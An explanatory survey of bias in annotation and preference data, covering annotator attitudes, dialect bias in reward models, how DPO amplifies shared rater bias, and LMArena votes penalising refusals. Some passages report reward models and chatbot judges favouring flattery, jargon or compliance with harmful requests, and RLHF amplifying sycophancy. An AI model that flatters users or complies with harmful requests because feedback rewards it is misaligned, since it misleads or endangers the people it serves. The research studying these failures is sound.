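The sex of Wikipedia's raters predicted little about how they would label a comment. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) measured beliefs more directly, using seven scales for attitudes such as empathy, traditionalism, insistence on "proper" language, support for free speech and racist beliefs. For the altruism scale, for instance, annotators said how important principles such as "caring for the weak" were in their lives. Annotators who scored high on racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black remarks as toxic.

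Such annotators are stricter than others about one kind of tweet and more lenient about another, and the two tendencies could cancel out in an average over all tweets. A comparison of average scores, like the one between men and women on Wikipedia, could therefore miss a serious bias. The attitudes also tend to occur together. Conservative annotators scored higher on traditionalism, linguistic purism, support for free speech and racist beliefs, while liberal annotators scored higher on empathy, altruism and belief in the harm of hate speech. It is therefore unclear from the correlations whether an annotator who rates a tweet in the dialect as toxic is reacting to the author's race, the grammar or the swearing.

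Political bias in labels varies widely in size. *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (2020) gathered eight labels for each opinion and used a statistical model to separate the annotators' habits from the difficulty of the items. Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as other annotators to label a typical opinion "agree". An effect that small would do little harm to a dataset with a reasonable mix of annotators, provided the labels are also spread among them. Demartini and colleagues point out that in paid crowd work a very few annotators often supply most of the labels, so a panel that looks balanced may still reflect the opinions of a handful of its members.

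*High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024) examined a model trained on expert annotators' ratings of emotion in texts. The annotators were told to estimate how positive or negative each text was, not how they felt about it, but the model still showed signs of bias towards well-known politicians. According to the paper, the most likely explanation is that annotators let their politics affect their ratings when a text mentioned a politician, and the model was then trained to treat those ratings as correct. The comparison of men and women lacked a cue like a politician's name, which appears in the text and predicts which way the annotators will lean.

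The link to the annotators' own beliefs is suggestive at best. On a political questionnaire, their economic views varied, but their social views tended to be progressive. All 15 who answered agreed that gay people should be free to live as they choose. Comparing annotators with one another would not reveal the influence of such a shared opinion, but testing the model's output could, even if nobody's politics were known. A program can also infer an annotator's rule from their labels without a questionnaire, as researchers have done with the DICES safety ratings.

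### Reminders, evidence and reflection

If annotators' opinions affect their labels, a developer might warn them to watch for it. In *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju first designed a way to measure the effect. Workers read statements on ten disputed topics, such as abortion and capital punishment, with two statements for and two against the main position on each. They follow written rules and examples to mark each statement as "biased" or "neutral", and only then say how far they agree with the main position. Anyone who applies the rules evenly should label both sides alike. Hube and colleagues expected workers to see statements as more neutral when they agreed with them.

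*Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (2019) found that workers with strong opinions produced biased labels. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023), summarizing that work, adds that experience did not prevent this bias.

The original design paper lists three remedies: balance the labels between workers of opposing opinions, give less weight to strongly biased workers, or make workers aware of their biases. Balancing needs enough people on each side, and it would not have helped with the emotion ratings, where the annotators shared the same opinion on some questions. Giving biased workers less weight requires someone to decide which opinions count as bias. Reminding workers of their biases is easiest, but it relies on them noticing the influence of a belief that seems plainly true to them. The emotion study gives some reason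 to doubt that this works, since its annotators were already told to keep their own reactions out of the ratings.

Having annotators consult evidence has firmer support. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) asked liberal and conservative crowd workers to rate possible misinformation on a seven-point scale. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was 0.819 when workers used only the item itself, 0.876 when they searched for evidence, and 0.904 when they reviewed evidence.

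The researchers also compared the workers with journalists. Without evidence, it took between seven and eight workers to match one journalist and more than 54 to match two. With a search for evidence, it took between three and four workers to match one journalist and about seven to match two. The figure of more than 54 illustrates shared bias, which extra workers could not reduce but evidence did.

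The method suits claims that can be checked against evidence. An annotator can't look up whether a joke is offensive, but could look up how speakers of a dialect use a word. The instructions in Sap and colleagues' experiment included that kind of fact, which may be part of why they worked.

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked more of annotators than a reminder does. Thirty crowd workers rated the fairness of two short texts, a job advertisement for a secretary and a skincare advertisement. They then highlighted the passages that had influenced them, linked those passages to the parts of their identity that seemed relevant, such as gender, class or native language, and explained the connection.

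The exercise helped some of them notice problems they had missed. One woman had rated the job advertisement "very fair", then reflected that its demand for native English speakers would shut out bilingual people with perfect English. A dataset that kept only her rating would still record the advertisement as very fair. Others acknowledged that they could not judge what a disabled person or a member of an ethnic minority would think of the text. Some barely took part, including one man whose whole explanation for a passage was the word "Women".

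The study was qualitative and had no comparison group, so it cannot show how often such reflection changes labels or whether the changes are improvements. Workers took 32 minutes on average for two texts, including some preparatory exercises, and several found it upsetting to revisit discrimination or uncomfortable to admit to privilege. At that rate, a collection the size of the larger Twitter one would take more than 26,000 hours with a single annotator per tweet. Such lengthy reflection is realistic for a small sample of difficult items, or for the people who write the instructions.

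Developers can also show annotators a model's explanation while they label, but even a suggestion without an explanation has mixed effects. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) had 50 people judge real disputes between customers and merchants from Dianping, a Chinese review platform. People working alone leaned towards the merchants in several situations, such as when a merchant made a threat or offered compensation. A second group received suggestions they believed came from an AI, although the researchers had prepared them from real moderators' judgments. The suggestions weakened four biases and removed one, but strengthened another and introduced a new one.

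### Dialect in reward models

Chatbot developers now face the dialect problem in the reward models that score responses during training. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models that did relatively well on RewardBench, a public test. Each test item has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, and a reward model is right when it scores the preferred response higher. The researchers took 1,843 items that involved no programming and used software to rewrite them in African American English, which they call African American Language. The software applied ten pronunciation rules and ten grammar rules, such as dropping "is" from "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?"

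All 17 models were less accurate on the rewritten items. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average and by seven at most, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 of the models. Some of the new errors were serious. When the question about the PIN was in mainstream English, one model scored a refusal higher than a response that disclosed the number, but it reversed that ranking when the question was in the dialect.

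When the prompt was in the dialect, every model also tended to score a response in mainstream English above the same response in the dialect. A chatbot trained to raise its score would thus learn to answer speakers of the dialect in mainstream English.

The evidence for a general bias against the dialect is weaker. On the rewritten items, all 17 models gave higher scores to the mainstream versions. Mire and colleagues then used 2,365 texts that people had written or spoken in the dialect, mostly tweets, each with a human translation into mainstream English. Six models scored the mainstream versions higher, nine scored the dialect higher, and two showed no reliable difference. The rewriting software may explain the change in results. When speakers of the dialect judged the output of its pronunciation rules, they gave it 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural,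 so the models may have given lower scores to awkward English. Or the tweets may have been a poor test, since they had no prompts and did not resemble a chatbot's responses. People would have to write prompts and responses in the dialect to settle the matter.

The study also does not trace the bias to particular trainers, and developers seldom publish much about who annotated their preference data. Mire and colleagues partly attribute the loss of accuracy to how little African American English these datasets contain. If so, the cause differs from the one in the hate-speech collections, where annotators saw many tweets in the dialect and labelled most of them offensive. Annotators who compare two responses in mainstream English cannot choose one in the dialect, however well instructed they are, so developers would need to include responses in the dialect.

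It is not obvious that those responses should be in the dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Some of these users may want the standard English replies that reward models score higher. The loss of accuracy is harder to excuse, because a request for someone else's PIN should be refused in either variety of English.

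## Names in chatbot feedback: a bias that raters share

Mire and colleagues could not trace the dialect bias in reward models to particular trainers. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) avoided this problem by simulating 60 annotators and setting each one's bias themselves. They signed chatbot responses with names that suggest a gender and a race, made the annotators favour some names over others, and trained chatbots on the votes. They could then measure how much of the bias passed to the chatbots. The experiment shows what training does with a bias that most annotators share, but it is not evidence that real annotators favour such names.

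### From votes to a chatbot's behaviour

Developers usually interpret preference data with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden quality score, the reward r(x, y), and that people choose the better of two responses more reliably when the gap between their rewards is larger:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

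Two equally good responses have a gap of 0, so each wins half the votes. With a gap of 1, the better response wins 73% of the votes, and the formula treats the other 27% as chance.

Training then pulls the chatbot in two directions. It should earn high rewards, but it should also stay close to the reference model, which is the chatbot as it was before any training on votes. A number β sets the strength of the second pull. Write π_ref(y | x) for the probability that the reference model gives response y to prompt x, and π(y | x) for the same probability after training. The best compromise is

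π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this formula backwards. If training has raised a response's probability, the formula gives the reward that would justify the rise: r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Both responses to a prompt share the same Z(x), so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. A developer can therefore put the chatbot's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjust them until they fit the votes, with no separate reward model. For a winning response y_w and a losing response y_l, direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises the average of

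−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

Nothing in this expression records why y_w won. Ferrara and colleagues add a possible reason. Let δ be 1 if a response has some attribute, such as a woman's name in the signature, and 0 if it does not. Annotator k votes as if each response's reward were r(x, y) + θ_k δ(x, y), where θ_k is that annotator's bias towards the attribute:

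P_k(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) + θ_k[δ(x, y₁) − δ(x, y₂)])

The bias has no effect when both responses have the attribute or both lack it. Ordinary DPO is the special case in which every θ_k is zero.

### How a small tilt becomes a large one

Suppose every annotator has a bias of 0.3 towards women's names. When two answers are equally good, the one signed with a woman's name wins σ(0.3), or 57%, of the votes. A chatbot that matched these vote shares would sign with a woman's name 57% of the time.

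DPO can make the model's bias much stronger than the bias in the votes. It treats the tilt of 0.3 as part of the reward, so the formula for the best compromise multiplies the odds of a woman's name by e^(0.3/β). With β at 0.1, the value in Ferrara and colleagues' experiments, the multiplier is e^3, or about 20. A model that started out using women's and men's names equally often would then use women's names about 95% of the time. Even with a tilt of 0.1, which corresponds to only 52.5% of the votes, it would use them 73% of the time.

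The method is meant to multiply preferences that reflect real differences in quality. If 57% of people choose an answer because it is clearer, the chatbot should give the clearer answer nearly every time. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should be able to recognize the misconception, but it should not repeat it in half of its answers on the subject. The method also multiplies a bias that raters share, because votes based on bias look the same as votes based on clarity.

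Training can make a behaviour more common even when it does not earn a higher reward on average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the condition under which optimisation amplifies a behaviour such as agreeing with the user's mistakes. Because optimisation weights responses exponentially by reward, a few flattering responses with extremely high scores can outweigh many with low ones.

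### Sixty simulated annotators

Ferrara and colleagues took 7,177 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a public collection, and added first-name signatures to most of them. The 89 names came from published lists used in discrimination studies, and each suggests a gender and a race (white or black). In some pairs, the same response appeared under two different names, so only the name could affect the vote. In others, both the name and the quality differed, or only the quality did.

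Four simulated annotators voted on each pair using the formula with the bias term, and GPT-4's scores stood in for true quality. On average, their bias was about 1 towards women's names and about 1 towards black-coded names, although one group of 20 leaned slightly towards white-coded names. When only the name differed, women's names received about 72% of the votes and black-coded names about 67%.

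The researchers trained two open models, with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, both far smaller than the leading chatbots. The table shows the probability each model assigned to women's names and to black-coded names when signing an answer. The corrected version is the simplest one, which uses a single bias term per attribute for all annotators.

| Model and type of name | Reference model | After DPO | After corrected DPO | Share of shift removed |
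|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, women's | 50% | 96% | 55% | 89% |
| 0.5 billion, black-coded | 52% | 99% | 61% | 81% |
| 8 billion, women's | 47% | 97% | 49% | 95% |
| 8 billion, black-coded | 52% | 99% | 56% | 93% |

These shifts are large but well short of the theoretical optimum. If 72% of votes go to women's names, the formula implies odds of more than 10,000 to 1 in their favour. The DPO models, which were trained for only 1,000 small steps, reached a little under 30 to 1. Vote share also does not predict the final probability, since black-coded names won fewer votes than women's names but ended with a higher probability.

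Counting the signatures in the models' answers would have led an auditor to the wrong conclusion. The smaller reference model assigned black-coded names 52% of the probability, but 79% of its signed answers used a black-coded name. The usual way of generating text keeps a few likely beginnings and discards many unlikely ones, which favors black-coded names because many of them start with the same few letters, such as "La" or "Ta".

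The correction changes how much each vote affects training. At the start of ordinary DPO, every vote has a weight of 0.5. Once the corrected method has estimated a bias of 1, a vote for the favoured name has a weight of 0.27 and a vote against it has a weight of 0.73. When the answers are equally good, annotators with that bias cast 73% of their votes for the favoured name and 27% against it. The push towards the favoured name is therefore 0.73 × 0.27 and the push away from it is 0.27 × 0.73, so they cancel. The correction doesn't change the weight of votes between two answers with the same kind of name. After training, the developer keeps the chatbot and drops the bias term.

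Scores from a separate reward model, which saw the answers without their signatures, showed no loss of quality, and a third model with 7 billion parameters gave similar results. But the test favoured the correction, because the simulated annotators voted by exactly the formula that the correction assumes. That formula also gives each annotator one fixed bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether people's choices shift with their state while they work, which a single number per person cannot represent.

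### What the votes cannot settle

Suppose two annotators compare pairs of identical answers, one signed Emily and the other Greg. The first annotator chooses Emily 73% of the time, a tilt of 1, and the second chooses Emily 57% of the time, a tilt of 0.3. Each row of this table fits their votes equally well.

| Interpretation | Value of "Emily" as quality | First annotator's bias | Second annotator's bias | Optimal chatbot signs "Emily" |
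|---|---|---|---|---|
| The name has no value | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 50% |
| The second annotator is unbiased | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 95% |
| The biases average out to zero | 0.65 | 0.35 | −0.35 | 99.8% |

The first annotator's bias exceeds the second's by 0.7 in every row, so we can tell from the votes how the two differ, but not how much of their shared tilt is bias. The chatbot's behaviour depends on how much of it is bias, and the three interpretations produce very different chatbots.

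Ferrara and colleagues prove this for any number of annotators. Adding a constant c to the reward of every response that has the attribute, and subtracting c from every θ_k, leaves every predicted vote the same, because the gap between two responses gains c[δ(x, y₁) − δ(x, y₂)] from the rewards and loses the same amount from the bias. If θ_k is written as a shared average plus a personal deviation, the votes determine the deviations but not the average. The proof requires that shared comparisons link all the annotators, directly or through a chain of others. Collecting more votes does not help, because they would fit all the interpretations too.

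A display built only from votes can show a developer that raters usually prefer Emily to Greg, but not whether that preference is justified. The college's acceptance rates were ambiguous in the same way.

Something other than the votes must therefore decide the matter. In the main experiments, the researchers declared the names irrelevant and started training from the reference model with every bias at zero. The bias term then absorbed most of the shared tilt because the researchers let it learn much faster than the chatbot. When they trained the smaller chatbot by a different method and raised the chatbot's learning rate fourfold, the correction removed only 72% of the shift towards women's names and 55% of the shift towards black-coded names, down from 93% and 84%. The votes were the same and the estimated bias on gender hardly changed, but the chatbot had learned more of the tilt before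 the bias term could absorb it.

Starting from the reference model also preserves whatever bias it already has. A developer can instead choose a target. The researchers took the smaller DPO models, which gave women's names 96% of the probability and black-coded names 99%, and retrained them on their own answers with the names swapped and a fixed adjustment towards equality. This reduced the figures to 50% and 47% and required no new votes. An even split is a reasonable target for names, but the length of an answer has no obvious target. A small set of votes from people known to be unbiased would also provide the independent standard that the other votes lack. The researchers leave that for future work, and someone would first have to establish that those people are unbiased.

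### Why methods for disagreement fail

Ferrara and colleagues used the signed answers to test two existing methods for handling annotators who want different things. One of these, Group-DRO, gives extra weight to whichever group of annotators the model currently fits worst. It removed only 4 to 18% of the shift. All three groups favoured women's names, so reweighting the groups could not remove the bias.

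EM-DPO sorts annotators into types by their votes and trains a separate chatbot for each type. It put 54 to 58 of the 60 annotators into a single type, and women's names kept 92% of the probability. The shift on black-coded names was 61% smaller when averaged across its chatbots, but only because one of them had the opposite bias and partly offset the others.

BA-DPO produced nearly the same chatbot with an accurate bias estimate for each of the 60 annotators as it did with one estimate for all of them. The chatbot's input doesn't include which annotator cast which vote, so it can learn only what the annotators have in common.

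The individual estimates described the annotators well. They correlated with the true biases at 0.95 for gender and 0.98 for race, and predicted each person's later votes about as well as the true biases did. The single estimate predicted the votes of the dissenting group on race no better than chance. A developer could thus identify accurately who is biased, and by how much relative to the others, without having a better chatbot. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating such estimates as personal data.

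### Biases that nobody declares

The correction applies only to attributes that a developer names in advance and a program can read from the response. When the researchers declared gender but not race, black-coded names stayed at 99%. The correction for gender also largely failed, removing 28% of the shift instead of 89%. The chatbot's signatures had concentrated on black women's names, so the undeclared racial bias also preserved much of the gender bias.

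Correcting one bias can create another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence and were less often right on open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty had neither effect. The reward model still gave higher scores for features that correlate with quality, and once length was penalized, sounding confident was an easier way to raise the score.

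The usual tests would miss this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish removing a bias from moving it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. A developer has to examine what the retrained chatbot writes and measure several attributes at once. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that a bias had gone. Developers still need a list of attributes to measure, and researchers have used votes from the chatbot comparison site LMArena to look for ones that nobody had thought to list.

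### Real annotators and longer answers

Ferrara and colleagues knew of no public dataset that identifies its annotators and contains responses marked by gender or race. To test real people, they instead examined preferences for longer responses in MultiPref, which has 30,847 votes from 227 annotators, excluding ties. They called a response long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other response in the pair. In pairs with a long response, it received 73% of the votes.

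DPO made the smaller model's answers 96 tokens longer on average and the larger model's 68 tokens longer (a token is a word or part of a word). The correction removed 45 to 51% of the increase, much less than it removed with the simulated names. But removing the whole increase might be wrong, because long answers are sometimes better.

The researchers therefore also compared how well each chatbot's implied rewards predicted new votes when the two responses differed in length and when they did not. A chatbot that has learned to favour length should do better when the lengths differ. With DPO, the smaller model did 13 percentage points better on those pairs, and the correction reduced this gap to 2 points or less. In the larger model, the gap fell from 9 points to between 3 and 5.

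Despite this apparent success, other runs on the same data suggest that the smaller model had learned little from these votes apart from length, so little was left once the correction removed length. When the lengths differed, the model predicted about 64% of votes after DPO and about 53% after the correction. When the lengths were similar, it predicted about 52% in both cases. The test also still uses the annotators' own votes, which cannot show how long a good answer should be.

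R-DPO, a cruder method that penalises length directly, can overcorrect. It removed 77 to 89% of the increase but left both models leaning towards short answers. At the published penalty strength, it cut the smaller model's answers to 138 tokens, less than half their original length, and the answers contained more formatting than before.

Formatting also shows that amplification is hard to predict. Formatted responses won 73% of the votes against unformatted ones, the same share that long responses won against short ones, but DPO hardly changed how often the chatbots used formatting.

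### Gender and race in real votes

Models trained on real votes have also shown signs of social bias, though the data didn't record who voted. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, trained reward models on comments from Reddit, a discussion site, treating the comment with more upvotes as the winner. They then compared versions of the same answer that differed only in their opening sentence. In one model, trained on legal advice, the version that began "I am a woman" beat the version without an opening 99% of the time, and beat the version that began "I am a man" 90% of the time. Adding "I am a woman" to the worse of two answers lowered the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points.

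The preference seems to come from the Reddit data. Before this training, the underlying language models differed in their preferences, but afterwards they all favoured "I am a woman" over "I am a man" and "I am black" over "I am white". Models trained on a collection of machine-written responses from Anthropic mostly favoured answers with no such opening, and "I am white" over "I am black".

People rarely begin legal advice by stating their sex, so the reward models were extrapolating from something else in the comments, and the result doesn't show that Reddit's voters favour women. Kumar and colleagues reduced the effect by adding copies of the training examples that had random openings but kept the original votes. Examples about race also made the models somewhat less sensitive to statements about gender, so this remedy can have a small effect on attributes that the developer didn't specify.

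In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced bias from votes to output in video generators. They examined two collections in which people had chosen the better of two images. When one image showed a man and the other a woman, voters in the first collection preferred men for 18 of 26 activities, such as cooking or driving, while voters in the second preferred women for 11 of 18. So a developer who switches collections may reverse the bias.

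They also compared two video generators before and after training with reward models. When prompts gave a person's ethnicity but not their sex, the share of videos showing a man rose from 74% to 76% in one generator and from 88% to 92% in the other. Training on preferences thus added to the imbalance, but most of it was there already. When prompts mentioned no ethnicity, white people became slightly more common in one generator's videos and less common in the other's.

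Elle (2025) found in *Reward Model Perspectives* that reward models match the views of several demographic groups poorly and can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting the models to adopt a particular group's preferences was not enough to correct this.

### Reward models that go further than people

A reward model can also favour something that people do not want. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five surface features of chatbot answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers used a language model to produce 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models.

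The reward models' choices differed from the majority's in 39.4% of cases, and in more than half of the cases involving jargon or vagueness. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose a response with more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12), while reward models were more likely to choose it (+0.36).

The reward models' training data offer a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 examples, when only one of two answers used jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. They may have liked the jargon, or those answers may have been better in other ways. Either way, a reward model trained on these choices can learn to reward jargon itself. When Bharadwaj and colleagues separated jargon from the other differences between answers, their judges no longer favoured it, but the reward models did. If the reward for jargon fully reflected the 54.4% rate, the formula for the optimal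 chatbot, with β at 0.1, would raise the probability of the answer with jargon from 50% to 85%.

Reward models exaggerated only some human preferences. Annotators had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and both the reward models and the new judges strongly favoured lists. The reward models also did not favour flattery more than people did. But three commercial chatbots, which the researchers used as judges, chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Developers who replace human annotators with such chatbots could therefore add a bias that the people did not have.

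To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues added examples in which the losing answer was rewritten to contain more of an unwanted feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of improvements on vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had not favoured the altered answers more than people did on those two features, so the new examples made them favour such answers too little.

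## LMArena votes: describing what feedback rewards

To correct a bias as Ferrara and colleagues did, a developer must first know what to declare, and nobody can read tens of thousands of pairs of long answers to find out. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that automatically drafts a list of what the feedback rewards, and applies it to seven collections of preference data. One collection comes from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, receive answers from two chatbots and vote for the one they prefer.

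### From two answers to a list of features

The obvious way to explain a vote is to ask a language model for the likely reason, as Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues did in *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024). They showed a model pairs of answers along with people's choices, and asked it to propose rules behind each choice, such as preferring the more polite answer. They grouped similar rules, kept one from each group, had a model apply each of these to the pairs, and retained the ones that best matched people's choices. In constitutional AI, a model gives feedback by following written principles. This method is called inverse because it derives principles from feedback.

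Movva and colleagues analyse the answers first and use the votes only in the last step. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. Subtracting one answer's list from the other's gives a new list that represents how the two answers differ. A person can't interpret this list, because no single number stands for a recognisable quality such as politeness.

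To make the record readable, the researchers train a sparse autoencoder on it, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a set of features, nearly all of which are zero for any one input. The one used here has 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. Because so few are active at a time, each feature tends to represent a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as one answer using lists and the other not. A feature's value is positive when the first answer has more of the quality and negative when the second does. The researchers train a separate autoencoder for each dataset.

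To describe each feature, the researchers gave GPT-5 five pairs with high values and asked what set the answers apart. They repeated this with different pairs to get five candidate descriptions. A smaller model read each description and judged which answer in each of 300 other pairs fitted it better. The researchers kept the description whose judgments correlated best with the feature's values, and dropped the feature if that correlation was not statistically significant. Between 16 and 31 of the 32 features remained, depending on the dataset. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, so some descriptions may fit their features only loosely.

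Only then do the votes come in. For each feature, the researchers fit the formula

P(first answer wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model, z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are numbers estimated from the votes. A positive β means that answers with more of the feature tend to win when length is held fixed. Length matters here because refusals are usually short, and without the last term a penalty for refusing might only be a penalty for brevity.

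For each feature, Movva and colleagues report the win rate of answers that have more of it than their rivals, minus the win rate of answers that have less. On LMArena, this difference is −31 points for refusing a request. When the two answers are equally long, the one that refuses wins about 34.5% of the votes and its rival about 65.5%.

### What a dataset can measure

Annotators can express a preference only between answers that differ, so Movva and colleagues distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences from its expressed preferences. Measurable preferences are the ways in which the paired answers vary, and expressed preferences are the features that predict the votes. The autoencoder and the descriptions identify the measurable preferences without any votes, so a developer could check them before paying annotators.

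PRISM and Community Alignment show why this is worth doing. Participants in both received the same instruction to start conversations about their values. PRISM's answers came from 21 chatbots and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the chatbot engaged with the subject. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers to each request and was told to express diverse values, so the answers differed in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or thrift. None of the 31 features described in Community Alignment concerns refusals. Its annotators may have disliked refusals as much as LMArena's visitors did, but they had little chance to show it.

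A prejudice can go unseen for the same reason. Of the 160 feature descriptions across the seven datasets, none mentions race and only one mentions a sex. That feature, the presence of male characters, came from the Tulu 3 collection and made no difference to the win rate. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o supplied that collection's preferences, so the result is not evidence about people's preferences.

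The lack of other such features also does not show that voters were impartial. The answers may rarely have differed in the relevant way, or 32 features may have been too few. When Movva and colleagues allowed 128 features for Community Alignment, the number of distinct, well-described ones rose from 24 to 72, although a larger set did not improve the prediction of votes. The autoencoder would also probably fail to capture a first name at the bottom of a long answer, even if it strongly swayed voters, because the name barely changes the answer's meaning.

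### What annotators preferred

The table lists some of the expressed preferences. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF are datasets for training chatbots to be helpful and harmless. The Reddit votes are upvotes, as before.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Difference in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
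| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Annotators in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF voted against answers that complied with harmful requests, while LMArena's visitors voted against refusals. PRISM's annotators wanted a chatbot to discuss abortion or religion without taking sides.

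Each autoencoder learned its features separately, so the sizes of these figures are not strictly comparable. For a fairer comparison, the researchers had a language model look for the same 12 qualities in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena, and less likely in HH-RLHF. LMArena's visitors strongly favoured an informal tone, which carried the largest penalty in PRISM. Findeis and colleagues had found a similar contrast by their own method. A rule that puts neutrality ahead of information agreed with 58% of the PRISM votes it applied to, but 41% of those from LMArena.

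Developers often train a reward model on several such datasets at once. The model then receives contradictory votes, and the usual training procedure cannot represent the disagreement. The developer may not notice, since each dataset looks consistent on its own.

### How well the descriptions fit

Features that capture what drives the votes should be able to predict the votes. To test this, Movva and colleagues first removed requests with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming problems. The features scored 0.672 on average across five datasets, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. The features' share of the reward model's gain over chance, calculated for each dataset and then averaged, was 67%.

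Results varied widely around the average, with the features achieving 93% of the gain on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF. So a developer who finds nothing worrying among HH-RLHF's features has examined less than a third of what a reward model can learn from those votes.

Some of Community Alignment's annotators explained in writing why they preferred an answer, and the method never used these explanations. For 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether the annotator's explanation mentioned any of the pair's four active features. It found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The second figure is high, so many of the matches must be coincidental. The model also ignored direction, so an annotator who praised a list and one who complained about it would both match a feature about lists. The test shows that the features often concern something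 the annotator had in mind, but not that they explain the choice.

Three machine-learning researchers from outside the project also rated 47 of the features that predicted votes. By majority vote, they judged all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer. These ratings don't establish that the descriptions are accurate, because a description can be clear and seem useful but still be wrong.

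The description "refuses user's request" is inexact. The feature was active in 16% of LMArena's pairs, but a language model found an explicit refusal in only 8.8% of all pairs. At least 45% of the pairs with an active feature must therefore contain something milder, such as an evasive answer. Movva and colleagues advise treating descriptions as a starting point and reading examples with a range of feature values.

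They also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, taking the ten strongest features from each method on each of five datasets. Of their 50 features, 43 were statistically significant predictors of the votes, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. The earlier method did not find LMArena's preference for unsafe answers, and it tended to produce broad rules, such as answering with creativity and clarity. It did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, where eight of its rules and four of the newer features remained significant when both sets were included in the same regression.

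Researchers could suspect that refusals mattered without using either method, because Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, had already built a classifier for refusals and studied them in nearly 50,000 LMArena comparisons. The newer method picked out refusals without anyone specifying them in advance, and it also identified which votes were involved.

### Reversing 1,000 votes

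A penalty for refusals may be justified, because chatbots sometimes refuse reasonable requests. Movva and colleagues therefore read the pairs in which the feature was strongest. In these pairs, one chatbot refused to write sexual or otherwise harmful material and the other wrote it. Visitors almost always voted for the one that complied.

The researchers reversed the votes in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the altered data. They tested it on RewardBench 2, whose safety section contains 450 requests. Each request comes with one answer that declines and three that comply, and the model should score the refusal highest. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. In Malik and colleagues' example, a user asks for a detailed guide to building a tattoo gun at home.

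After training on the original votes, the reward model scored 8.9%, so it had learned to favour compliance. With 1,000 votes reversed, it scored 46.2%. Its accuracy on the other sections, which include mathematics and following precise instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

Here, describing the votes led researchers to change the labels, which in turn changed the model. Sap and colleagues' experiment with dialect did not go beyond the labels. But the fault in this case was a preference for unsafe answers rather than a prejudice against a group, and the voters never reconsidered their choices. The researchers overruled those choices using a judgment about harmful requests that came from outside the data, because votes alone cannot identify a bias that most voters share.

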